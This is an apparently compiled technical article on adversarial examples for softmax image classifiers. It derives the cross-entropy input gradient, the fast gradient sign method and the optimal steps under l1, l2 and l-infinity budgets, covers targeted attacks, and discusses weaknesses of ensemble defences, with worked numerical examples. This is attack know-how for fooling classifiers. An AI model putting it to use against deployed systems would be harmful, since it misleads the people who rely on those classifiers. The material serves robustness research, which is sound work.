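# Loss gradients and first-order adversarial perturbations in softmax classifiers

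## Softmax classifiers, cross-entropy and small adversarial changes

An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel as a list of numbers and returns a label such as "cat" or "seven". It is typically a neural network whose last step is the softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities. Engineers train the network by adjusting its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how little probability the network gives to the correct label. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and change the image in a direction that increases the loss. A change too faint for a person to notice is often enough to produce a wrong label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The main tool for finding one is the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the image. The mathematics holds for any input made of real numbers, though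 most of the experiments are on images.

### From scores to a loss

Write the input as a vector x with d coordinates; for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. From x the network computes one real number for each of K classes, z_1 to z_K. These scores are the logits. They may be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax converts them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

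The exponential makes every entry positive, and the division makes the entries sum to one. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is always the one with the highest logit. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) traces the name "softmax" to the "hard" arg max, which assigns 1 to the largest score and 0 to the others; the softmax is a smooth version of that rule. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

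The correct label also takes the form of a vector. The one-hot label e_y has a 1 in the position of the true class y and zeros elsewhere. Cross-entropy compares this vector with the probabilities by summing −(label entry) × log p_k over all classes, and since every label entry but one is zero, a single term survives, as *On Dissipativity of Cross-Entropy Loss in Training ResNets* (2024) spells out:

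L = −log p_y

The logarithm is the natural one. Suppose a three-class network gives an input the logits (2, 1, 0). The exponentials sum to 11.107, and the rest follows by division:

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Loss if this class is true | Margin if this class is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.408 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 1.408 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 2.408 | −2 |

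The last column gives the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. If class 1 is the true class here, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.408.

Although L contains only the probability of the true class, that probability depends on every logit through the denominator. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) makes the point for training, where raising one output of the softmax automatically lowers the rest. For an attacker it means that there are two ways to raise the loss, pushing the true logit down or pushing any competitor up. Dividing through by exp(z_y) shows this directly:

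L = log(1 + the sum of exp(z_j − z_y) over all competing classes j)

Loss usually falls as the margin grows, but the two can rank predictions differently. A loss below log 2, about 0.693, guarantees a correct prediction, because the true class then holds more than half of the probability. A loss above log K guarantees an error. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. If class 1 is the true class, probabilities of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) give a correct prediction with a loss of 0.916, while (0.45, 0.54, 0.01) give a wrong one with a lower loss of 0.799.

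An attacker cares about the error but uses the loss to choose a perturbation. The error is a step function of the input, either 0 or 1, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to change the input. The loss varies smoothly with the logits, so it has a direction of increase.

### Two gradients from one backward pass

The loss depends on the network's weights θ, on the input x and on the label y. Training lowers it by changing θ. In lecture notes for a course at MIT, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the attack beside it as a mirror image, in which θ is a constant and the search runs over the input:

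Training: minimise L(θ, x, y) over θ

Attack: maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over small changes δ

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, while the search for an adversarial change uses the input gradient g, which consists of the derivatives of the loss with respect to each coordinate of x, with the weights fixed. If g is 3 at some pixel, brightening that pixel by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003.

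The naive way to obtain g is to nudge each coordinate in turn and rerun the network. This takes d + 1 runs, or more than 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and gives only an approximation. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient exactly, using a small multiple of the computation needed for one run. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, calls this the "cheap gradient principle". *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the multiple below 6, and typically at 2 to 3, regardless of the number of coordinates. Backpropagation needs extra memory because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of the forward run.

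Backpropagation starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits and works down through the layers by the chain rule. At each layer it performs two multiplications, one for the gradient of the layer's weights and one for the gradient of the layer's input, which the layer below needs. Ordinary training skips the second multiplication at the bottom layer because it doesn't need the gradient of the network's input. An attacker performs that multiplication to get g. Computing the weight gradients and computing g therefore share nearly all of their arithmetic.

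Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, built a training method on this overlap, taking both gradients from the same backward pass. They also timed training with separate passes, which computed seven input gradients before each weight update. If an input gradient takes about as long to compute as a weight gradient, this training should take roughly eight times as long as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it took about seven times as long, 5,418 minutes against 780.

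In large networks, even one extra backward pass per example takes significant computation. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces this pass with a linear prediction of the gradient from a hidden layer's activations during the forward pass. This produces more than six times as many successful one-step attacks in the same time as the usual method, although a smaller share of attempts succeeds.

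All of this assumes that the attacker has access to the weights. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, but researchers make it to test a system against the worst case. A model that withstands an attacker who can compute g exactly is less likely to be fooled by one who has to estimate it.

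An attack is first-order if all it uses at any point is the value of the loss and its gradient there. Those two pieces of information define a straight-line approximation to the loss around x:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

Here g·δ is the sum, over all coordinates, of the gradient entry times the change in that coordinate. A second-order method would add a term for how the gradient changes with x. A first-order attack can still take many steps, as long as it recomputes the gradient at each new point.

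### What counts as a small change

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example as an input x′ that lies within a distance ε of the original x and receives a different predicted label. The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, and ε is the budget. Behind the formula stands an assumption about people, namely that a person would give x and x′ the same label. No formula for human judgement exists, so researchers substitute a norm, a measure of the length of δ. Three are common:

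- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes over all coordinates.
- The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate.

The l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms can rank the same perturbations differently by size. For an image of 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.01, an l2 norm of 0.28 and an l1 norm of 7.84. Changing one pixel by 0.28 gives 0.28 under all three. The two perturbations are the same size in l2, but the single-pixel change is 28 times as large as the other in l-infinity and 1/28 as large in l1. Much of the work on one-step attacks uses an l-infinity budget, which lets an attacker alter every pixel at once, provided that no pixel changes by more than ε.

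Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses two typical l-infinity budgets: 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The denominator is 255 because image files usually store brightness in 8 bits, and so in steps of 1/255 of the full range. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a principled reason for a budget below one step. The file discards changes that small, so no sensible classifier should respond to them. Both of Robey's budgets are larger than this. Goodfellow et al. themselves used 0.25 for MNIST, and defended it on the grounds that the pixels are essentially either ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The larger budgets therefore rest on a judgement about human eyesight rather than on the precision of the data.

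A perturbation with a large norm can also leave an image's content unchanged. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels a great deal but doesn't alter what the photograph shows. Mądry and colleagues list small rotations and shifts among the perturbations that norm budgets fail to capture.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, and it usually works by raising the loss for the true class. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label t, and it works by lowering the loss computed as if t were the true class. In the three-class example with class 1 true, an untargeted attack succeeds once either of the other logits exceeds that of class 1, and the nearest is 1 behind. An attack targeting class 3 must close a gap of 2 and also put class 3 ahead of class 2. Targeted success is harder to achieve and often more meaningful. Wiyatno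 and colleagues point out that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, so an untargeted attack can succeed merely by confusing two similar dogs.

### How the subject began

Attempts to fool classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group at Google and Battista Biggio's group independently used gradients to search for inputs that a classifier would get wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and showed that deep image classifiers are vulnerable to them.

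"Intriguing properties of neural networks" posed the search as a targeted problem: given an image and a wrong label, find the perturbation with the smallest l2 norm that makes the network output that label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Because this is hard to solve exactly, the paper instead minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, repeating the minimisation with different weights until the network output that label. It used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates how the loss curves from gradients at a series of points, so a single image could require many passes through the network. The procedure is exact only for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, which neural networks do not have, so the perturbations it found were not necessarily the smallest possible.

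The adversarial changes were small. One MNIST network with two hidden layers misclassified 1.64% of the test digits. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. The failure therefore depended on the direction of the change. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, classified every altered photograph displayed as an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples for that network was 0.0065.

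Softmax classifiers with no hidden layer, whose logits are linear in the pixels, failed at distortions about as small as those that fooled the deeper networks (0.062 in one case), which did not fit the idea that depth was to blame. Perturbations also partly transferred between models. The digits altered to fool the network above caused a 6.6% error rate in a second, wider network that otherwise made no mistakes on the training images. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the input space that random sampling near an image would hardly ever hit.

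A year later, Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens argued instead that the networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. If the loss is nearly linear around x, the gradient at x determines the best small step, and the long search is unnecessary. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every coordinate by the maximum allowed amount, up or down according to the sign of its entry in g. Because FGSM needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, it made it practical to generate adversarial examples in bulk and train networks on them. The earlier optimisation required too much computation for this.

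## The gradient of the loss with respect to the input

The input gradient has an exact formula that holds for every softmax classifier with a cross-entropy loss, whatever network sits below the softmax. It has two factors, because the input affects the loss only through the logits. One factor is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. The other is the Jacobian J, a matrix with one row per class and one column per input coordinate. Row k of J is ∇z_k, the gradient of logit k with respect to x. The chain rule combines the two:

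g = Jᵀ (∂L/∂z)

The derivative of the loss with respect to a single coordinate x_i is the sum, over the classes, of each logit's effect on the loss times x_i's effect on that logit. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, split the gradient in the same way to analyse attacks. The loss function determines a direction in logit space, and a backward pass turns it into a direction in input space.

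### The derivative at the logits

The shortest derivation starts by taking the logarithm of the softmax, as in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023). The loss then becomes a difference of two terms:

L = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_y

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is p_k. The second term contributes −1 if k is the true class and nothing otherwise. Stacking the K derivatives into a vector gives

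∂L/∂z = p − e_y

This vector is the residual, the prediction minus the label. In the three-class example from the previous section, with probabilities (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and class 1 true, the residual is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). Raising the first logit by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.00335, and raising the second by 0.01 increases it by about 0.00245.

A longer derivation goes through the softmax itself. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) applies the quotient rule to obtain the derivatives of each probability:

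∂p_i/∂z_i = p_i (1 − p_i)

∂p_i/∂z_n = −p_i p_n, for n different from i

Since L = −log p_y, its derivative with respect to any logit is −1/p_y times the derivative of p_y. This equals −(1 − p_y) for the true logit and p_k for a competing logit k, in agreement with the first derivation. The 1/p_y from the logarithm cancels the p_y from the softmax. An attacker who lowered p_y directly, without the logarithm, would follow the same direction at each point, but the gradient would be only p_y times as large. That factor would harm training, because an example with a true-class probability of 0.001 needs a large correction, and its gradient would be a thousand times smaller without the logarithm.

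Neither derivation depends on how the network computes its logits. Katzir and Elovici (2019) make this point in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* and credit the first formal derivation to a 1997 conference paper by Dunne and Campbell. *Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) derives the equivalent result for two classes and a single logit, where the gradient is the predicted probability of class 1 minus a label of 0 or 1. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares the residual with the one in ordinary regression, where the gradient of the squared error is also the difference between estimate and observation. Both are cases of a general result for exponential families, a class of probability distributions that includes the normal and the categorical. If the label is a probability vector q that spreads its weight over several classes,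 the gradient at the logits is p − q.

### From the logits to the input

Substituting the residual into the chain rule gives the formula for the input gradient:

g = Jᵀ (p − e_y)

A small model shows the arithmetic. Let the input have two coordinates, x = (1, 1), and let each logit be the dot product of x with a weight vector, with no biases. The weight vectors are (1, 1) for class 1, (2, −1) for class 2 and (−1, 1) for class 3. The logits are then 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier table, so the probabilities and the residual carry over. Because each logit is linear in x, its gradient is simply its weight vector, and the three weight vectors are the rows of J. With class 1 true,

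g = −0.335 (1, 1) + 0.245 (2, −1) + 0.090 (−1, 1)

With unrounded probabilities this comes to about (0.065, −0.489). The loss at x is 0.4076. Lowering the second coordinate from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss to 0.4125. This increase of 0.0049 is about 0.01 × 0.489, which matches the second entry of g. The same reduction in the first coordinate would barely change the loss.

The positive first entry may look wrong, since raising the first coordinate also raises the logit of the true class. The explanation is that the loss depends on how that logit compares with the others. Writing out the product Jᵀ(p − e_y) gives

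g = (p_1 ∇z_1 + … + p_K ∇z_K) − ∇z_y

The bracket is the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. In the example it is (1.065, 0.511), while the gradient of the true class's logit is (1, 1). Increasing the first coordinate raises the true logit at a rate of 1 and the average at a rate of 1.065, so the true class's probability falls. *ECSEL* (2026), which builds interpretable classifiers from explicit equations, derives the corresponding rule for probabilities. A feature increases the probability of a class only if the feature's effect on that class's logit exceeds the probability-weighted average effect over all classes. *ECSEL* differentiates with respect to the logarithms of the features, so it measures proportional changes, but the algebra is the same.

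### Size and direction

The entry of the residual for the true class is p_y − 1. Because the probabilities sum to one, this equals minus the sum of the probabilities of the competing classes. Each competing probability therefore occurs twice in g, once multiplying ∇z_k and once multiplying −∇z_y. Pairing these terms gives

g = sum over k ≠ y of p_k ∇(z_k − z_y)

Each difference vector ∇(z_k − z_y) is the direction in which class k gains on the true class fastest, for a step of given Euclidean length. In the example, the difference vectors are (1, −2) for class 2 and (−2, 0) for class 3, so

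g = 0.245 (1, −2) + 0.090 (−2, 0)

which again is (0.065, −0.489). The weights 0.245 and 0.090 add up to 1 − p_y, or 0.335. Taking out this total leaves a true weighted average:

g = (1 − p_y) × sum over k ≠ y of q_k ∇(z_k − z_y), with q_k = p_k / (1 − p_y)

The weights q_k are positive and sum to one. They are the probabilities that the softmax would give if the true class did not exist:

q_k = exp(z_k) / (sum over j ≠ y of exp(z_j))

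For the example they are 0.731 and 0.269. The average is (0.193, −1.462), and multiplying it by 0.335 recovers g.

The true logit does not occur in q_k, so the network's confidence in the correct answer affects only the factor 1 − p_y. For example, adding a bias of 3 to class 1 changes the logits to (5, 1, 0). The factor 1 − p_y falls from 0.335 to 0.024, and g shrinks by a factor of about 14 to (0.005, −0.036) without changing direction. In exact arithmetic, an attack that uses only the direction of g would be unaffected, but at very high confidence the entries of g can become too small for a computer to represent.

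The average sets the direction of g, and the size of g is 1 − p_y times the length of the average. The average can't be longer than the longest difference vector, and it can be much shorter when the difference vectors point in opposing directions. In the example, the difference vectors have lengths of 2.24 and 2, while their average has a length of 1.47. Difference vectors can also cancel completely. Take a one-dimensional input at x = 0 and three logits, with 0.5 for the true class, x for the second and −x for the third. The two competitors have equal probabilities and difference vectors of +1 and −1, so g is zero. A step of slightly more than 0.5 in either direction still changes the predicted class. The loss at x = 0 is 0.794, so the zero gradient is not caused by high confidence.

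How far the nearest competitor dominates the average depends on gaps between logits. The ratio of two weights is

q_j / q_k = exp(z_j − z_k)

A competitor whose logit is 1 lower than another's gets 1/2.7 of the other's weight. If its logit is 5 lower, it gets about 1/148, and if 10 lower, about 1/22,000. With a handful of classes, one or two competitors usually account for nearly all of the average, but with many classes, the competitors with lower logits can together outweigh the nearest one. ImageNet classifiers typically have 1,000 classes. If the nearest competitor's logit is 5 higher than each of the other 998, it receives 13% of the weight, because the others' combined weight is 998 × exp(−5), or about 6.7, times its own. If its logit is 10 higher, it receives 96%.

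The competitor with the highest logit is also not always the easiest to reach. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, treat the logits as linear around x and calculate the distance to each competitor's boundary, the surface on which the two logits are equal. For Euclidean length,

distance to class k = (z_y − z_k) / (length of ∇(z_k − z_y))

In the example this distance is 1/2.24 = 0.45 for class 2 and 2/2 = 1 for class 3, so class 2 is closer on both measures. Changing class 3's weight vector to (−5, 1) and its bias to 4 keeps its logit at x at 0, so all the probabilities stay the same, but its difference vector becomes (−6, 0) and the distance to its boundary falls to 0.33. Class 3 is now the easier target, although its logit is further behind. The gradient partly reflects this, changing to (−0.295, −0.489), because the longer difference vector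 contributes more to the sum even though its weight remains 0.090.

### Limits on the direction

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change g, because the entries of the residual sum to zero. In the example, adding the vector (5, 7) to all three weight vectors would raise every logit at x by 12 and change every row of J, but the difference vectors and g would stay the same. The same holds if a deep network adds the same function of x, however complicated, to all of its logits. Large entries in J therefore do not by themselves make the loss sensitive to the input.

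Even when the logits do separate, the direction that changes them most can differ from the direction of g. Roth and colleagues describe this direction of greatest change as the dominant singular vector of J, the unit step that produces the longest vector of logit changes. In the example it points along (2, −1), about 56 degrees from g. A small step in that direction raises the loss at a rate of 0.28 per unit of Euclidean length, compared with 0.49 along g. Roth and colleagues note that the loss determines which direction in logit space an attacker propagates back to the input, and that this direction generally differs from the one to which the network is most sensitive.

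Because g is a sum over competing classes, at any x it is a combination of K − 1 difference vectors and so lies in a subspace of at most K − 1 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 3,072 input coordinates, so the subspace for a given image has at most nine dimensions. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and 150,528 input coordinates, the limit is 999. Changing the label doesn't enlarge the subspace, because the difference between any two logits is a combination of their differences from one fixed class.

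The gradient g is further restricted within the subspace because the weights p_k are all positive. In the three-class example, the two difference vectors span the whole two-dimensional input space, but when class 1 is true, g lies in the wedge of about 117 degrees between (1, −2) and (−2, 0) for every x.

With two classes and linear logits, the wedge closes to a single direction. There is one competitor, which takes all of the weight, and its difference vector is the same everywhere:

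g = (1 − p_y)(w_k − w_y)

Here w_k and w_y are the weight vectors of the competing class and the true class. Changing x changes the length of g but never its direction, so an attacker can calculate the direction once and use it for all inputs with the same label. The direction is opposite for inputs with the other label.

Dbouk and Shanbhag use this property to explain why randomised ensembles had looked like a stronger defence than they were. A randomised ensemble is a group of classifiers from which the system draws one at random for each input. A natural attack follows the gradient of the expected loss. If the members are linear two-class models, each member's gradient is a positive multiple of its own fixed vector, and the expected gradient is a weighted sum of these vectors. This sum is the gradient direction of a single linear classifier, which need not be a member of the ensemble.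 In Dbouk and Shanbhag's two-member example, the perturbation budget is large enough to fool either member alone, which would cause an error half of the time, but a step along the summed direction fools neither.

They found a similar gap in deep networks when they attacked ensembles of two ResNet-20 networks, a small standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. An attack that took repeated steps along the expected gradient reduced accuracy to 61.1%, while one that worked through the members in turn reduced it to 40.7%. The linear result doesn't carry over exactly to such networks, but the experiment supports the explanation that adding gradients pointing toward different boundaries can produce a step that crosses none of them.

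### Linear models and deep networks

In a softmax model with linear logits, J is the weight matrix and does not depend on x, so only the residual varies between inputs. With three or more classes, the direction of g can still change, because changing x can change the relative probabilities of the incorrect classes, but all the gradients lie in one fixed subspace of at most K − 1 dimensions.

In a deep network J varies too. Roth and colleagues write it out for ReLU networks, whose hidden units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. At a given x, each unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off. The Jacobian is then a product of matrices:

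J(x) = W_L Φ_(L−1) W_(L−1) … Φ_1 W_1

W_1 to W_L are the weight matrices of the L layers. Each Φ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive unit. Only the Φ matrices depend on x. While x moves without switching any unit, J stays constant and the network behaves exactly like a linear softmax model with constant biases. J can jump when a unit switches.

Even two classes and two hidden units are enough to show the effect. Let z_1 = max(0, x_2) and z_2 = max(0, x_1), with class 1 true:

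| Input x | Units on | Difference vector ∇(z_2 − z_1) | 1 − p_y | Input gradient g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | both | (1, −1) | 0.500 | (0.500, −0.500) |
| (1, −1) | the unit for x_1 | (1, 0) | 0.731 | (0.731, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | the unit for x_2 | (0, −1) | 0.269 | (0, −0.269) |
| (−1, −1) | neither | (0, 0) | 0.500 | (0, 0) |

A linear model with two classes would have a single gradient direction for all four inputs. This network has three, and its gradient is zero at (−1, −1) because J is zero there, even though the residual is as large as at (1, 1). At each x, g still lies in the span of one difference vector. The limit of K − 1 dimensions applies separately at each point, so the gradients from many inputs can together span far more dimensions.

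### Aiming at a chosen class

For a targeted attack on class t, the loss to lower is L_t = −log p_t. The derivation is unchanged except for the label, so the gradient of this loss is Jᵀ(p − e_t). The attacker moves against it:

−∇L_t = Jᵀ (e_t − p) = sum over k ≠ t of p_k ∇(z_t − z_k)

Every term raises the target class relative to one other class. The class the network currently predicts has the largest weight because it has the highest probability. The overall factor is now 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 at the start of a typical attack, when the network assigns the target almost no probability.

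With class 3 as the target in the original three-class example, the attack direction is

0.665 (−2, 0) + 0.245 (−3, 2) = (−2.065, 0.489)

This is more than four times as long as the untargeted gradient (0.065, −0.489), and the angle between them is 111 degrees. A small step along the untargeted gradient therefore raises the loss for class 1 but lowers the probability of class 3. For class 2 as the target, the direction is (0.935, −1.511), only 24 degrees from the untargeted gradient, so an untargeted step in this example mostly moves the input toward class 2.

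The targeted and untargeted gradients differ by a simple amount. Both losses contain the same logarithm of summed exponentials, which cancels when one subtracts them:

L − L_t = z_t − z_y

Subtracting the gradient of the target-class loss from that of the true-class loss gives g − ∇L_t = ∇(z_t − z_y). An attacker who gives equal weight to raising the true-class loss and lowering the target-class loss therefore follows exactly the gradient of the logit difference, which does not involve the softmax probabilities.

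When there are only two classes, g equals p_t ∇(z_t − z_y) and the targeted direction is p_y ∇(z_t − z_y). They differ only in length, so a one-step attack that uses the signs should produce the same altered image from either. But Katzir and Elovici found that the untargeted sign attack mostly failed, while the targeted one succeeded, against a network trained to separate two MNIST digits. They had trained it with defensive distillation, which greatly enlarges the logits. Since the directions agree in exact arithmetic, rounding is the natural explanation. When p_t is close to zero, g can become too small for the computer to represent, while the targeted gradient remains large.

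Katzir and Elovici also argue that no defence could block targeted attacks without destroying the network's ability to learn, because a targeted attack uses the same residual, p − e_t, that training would use if t were the correct label. This shows that the residual must stay large, but it doesn't establish their conclusion. An attack multiplies the residual by derivatives with respect to the input, whereas training multiplies it by derivatives with respect to the weights. For example, the gradient with respect to the last layer's biases is always the whole residual, even where J is zero. A network could therefore, in principle, have a small input gradient for every target and still respond to training.

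### Exact identities and approximations

The formula g = Jᵀ(p − e_y), its two decompositions, the limit of K − 1 dimensions and the targeted version are all exact wherever the logits have derivatives. They don't depend on the perturbation being small, because they describe the gradient at one point. In a ReLU network, the derivatives don't exist at inputs where a unit is at the boundary between off and on, and software uses a conventional value there.

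In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) divide a targeted attack into three stages according to the network's confidence, and simplify the weighted sum in two of them. While the network gives at least 90% probability to some class r other than the target t, they approximate ∇L_t by the single difference ∇(z_r − z_t). When no class reaches 90%, they write the gradient as a weighted sum of differences. Once the target reaches 90%, they approximate the gradient by zero.

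The weighted sum is exact at every stage, with the probabilities as its weights, and it approaches the other two expressions as the confidence tends to 100%. The relation between the two losses shows that the error of the first-stage approximation is ∇L_r, the gradient of the loss calculated as if r were the true class. Its length is at most 1 − p_r times that of the longest difference vector measured from r, so at 90% confidence the error is at most a tenth of that vector's length. This is usually small, though it could matter if the discarded classes have much longer difference vectors than r and the target do. The final approximation describes only the gradient's size, not its direction, which stays well defined however small the gradient becomes. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that this distinction disappears in practice once every entry of the gradient falls below the computer's precision.

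Untargeted attacks have a similar shortcut, which keeps only the competitor with the highest logit. In the original example, this replaces g with 0.245 (1, −2) = (0.245, −0.489). The second entry is exact because class 3's difference vector is zero in that coordinate. The first entry is nearly four times its exact value, and the direction is off by 19 degrees, although both signs are right. In the version where class 3 has the weight vector (−5, 1), the exact gradient is (−0.295, −0.489), but the shortcut still gives (0.245, −0.489), so a sign-based attack using it would move the first coordinate the wrong way. The shortcut is accurate when the top competitor's logit is well above the others' and their difference vectors are not much longer than its own.

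The linear estimate of the loss at a nearby point is also inexact, even when J is constant. The logits then change linearly but the probabilities do not, so the residual changes between the two points. In the example, lowering the second coordinate from 1 to 0.5 gives classes 1 and 2 equal probability and raises the loss by 0.351, while the linear estimate of the increase is 0.245.

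## The step that raises the loss fastest within a budget

An attacker who has computed g still has to choose a perturbation. The ideal choice is the δ that makes L(x + δ) as large as possible among all perturbations whose norm is at most ε, but finding it is hard. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) points out that the difficulty arises even in linear regression, where the attacker has to maximise a convex function. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, describe the exact problem as intractable in general and replace the loss with its straight-line approximation, L(x) + g·δ. The first term doesn't depend on δ, so the problem becomes

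maximise g·δ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is whichever norm defines the budget. This linearised problem has a simple exact solution for each of the three common norms.

### Solutions for three norms

An l-infinity budget gives every coordinate its own allowance of ε, and using one allowance doesn't reduce the others. Coordinate i contributes g_i δ_i to the total, which is largest when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i. The best step is therefore

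δ = ε sign(g)

where the sign function returns 1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. This is the FGSM step, and its linear gain is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g.

Under an l2 budget, the coordinates share a single limit, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. The product g·δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between g and δ, so it is largest when δ has length ε and points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore ε g/‖g‖₂, and the gain is ε‖g‖₂.

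Under an l1 budget of ε, each unit of change in coordinate i can raise the loss by |g_i| to first order. The best step puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest |g_i|, which raises the loss by ε max|g_i|. If several coordinates tie, Roth and colleagues note that any division of the budget among them is equally good.

In the three-class example, x is (1, 1), class 1 is true and g is (0.065, −0.489). With ε = 0.1 the three solutions are:

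| Budget norm | Best step for the linearised loss | Predicted rise in loss | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| l2 | (0.013, −0.099) | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| l1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.049 | 0.053 |

All three are cases of one formula. The lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of |δ_i|^p, and for p greater than 1 the best step is

δ_i = ε sign(g_i) (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

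Setting p = 2 gives the step along g. As p grows, q approaches 1, the exponent approaches 0 and the step approaches ε sign(g). With p = 4, the first coordinate in the example moves 0.51 times as far as the second. This ratio is 0.13 under l2 and 1 under l-infinity. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which studies training on single-step attacks, uses these norms as a smooth substitute for l-infinity. When an entry of g changes sign, the matching coordinate of the sign step jumps between −ε and ε, while that of the lp step passes continuously through zero if at least one other entry of g is nonzero.

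In an image, each pixel must also stay between black and white. This changes little under an l-infinity budget, because each pixel still has its own interval, and the best step moves it as far as that interval allows in the direction of its gradient entry's sign. Under an l1 budget, a pixel may reach black or white before the attacker has used the whole budget. The attacker then changes the pixel with the next-largest gradient entry in absolute value, among those that can still move in the direction that raises the loss, and continues until the budget runs out.

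### The gain as a dual norm

The gains above involve a different norm of g for each norm of δ. The dual norm of a vector is the largest dot product that it can have with any vector of size at most 1 under the original norm. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) gives the pairs that matter here: l2 is its own dual, and l1 is the dual of l-infinity. The l-infinity norm is likewise the dual of l1. In every case

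largest linear gain = ε × (dual norm of g)

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues prove this as a general lemma. They explain that the dual norm appears because the attacker can choose δ to fit g, which makes the coordinates' contributions add up. If δ had random signs, the contributions would tend to cancel, and the expected linear gain would be zero.

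Comparing gains at the same ε doesn't establish which kind of attack is stronger, because the same ε allows larger perturbations under some norms than others. A step with an l1 norm of 0.1 also satisfies an l2 budget of 0.1, and a step with an l2 norm of 0.1 also satisfies an l-infinity budget of 0.1. The l-infinity budget therefore allows every step the other two allow, so its gain is always at least as large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest scaling the budget as ε_p = ε_∞ d^(1/p), which keeps the typical change per pixel comparable. For two coordinates and ε_∞ = 0.1, the l2 budget becomes 0.141 and the l1 budget 0.2. The predicted gains are then 0.055 for l-infinity, 0.070 for l2 and 0.098 for l1, the reverse of the order at equal ε.

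The formula for the Euclidean distance to a decision boundary extends to any norm if the dual norm of the difference vector replaces its Euclidean length. In the example, the l-infinity distance is 1/3 for class 2 and 2/2 = 1 for class 3, so no attack with a budget of 0.1 can change the label. The FGSM step with ε = 1/3 exactly reaches the boundary with class 2, and no smaller perturbation can reach it.

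### What taking signs keeps and discards

The sign of each entry of g shows whether to increase or decrease that coordinate. Taking only the signs discards the length of g and the relative sizes of its entries. The length is not needed, because multiplying g by a positive number changes the gain but not the best step.

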